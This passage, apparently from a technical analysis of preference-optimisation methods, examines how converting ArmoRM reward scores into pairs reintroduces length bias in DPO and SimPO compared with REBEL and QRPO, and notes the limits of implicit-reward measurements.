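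The team's explanation is that ArmoRM was trained to resist length bias, and that converting its scores into pairs brings the bias back. This is plausible because the team found that ArmoRM still favoured length on responses unlike those it had learned from, and a slight bias can decide which of two nearly equal responses wins. Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.001, caused by length, and another has a gap of 0.05, caused by quality. At the start of training, DPO pushes equally hard on both, while REBEL pushes 50 times harder on the second.

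The measurement has weaknesses. An implicit reward is β times a sum over tokens, and a policy's own tokens are on average more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if nothing in training favoured length. A weak link between length and implicit reward also doesn't guarantee short answers. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before the correction for length and 49.8 per cent after, which suggests that its answers were long.

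The explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO. On Magpie-Air, QRPO's labels came from single comparisons with a reference response, so a slight bias toward length could determine a label just as it determines the preferred response in a close pair. If QRPO avoided the bias with labels of 0 and 1, losing the original scores can't be the only reason DPO and SimPO acquired it.
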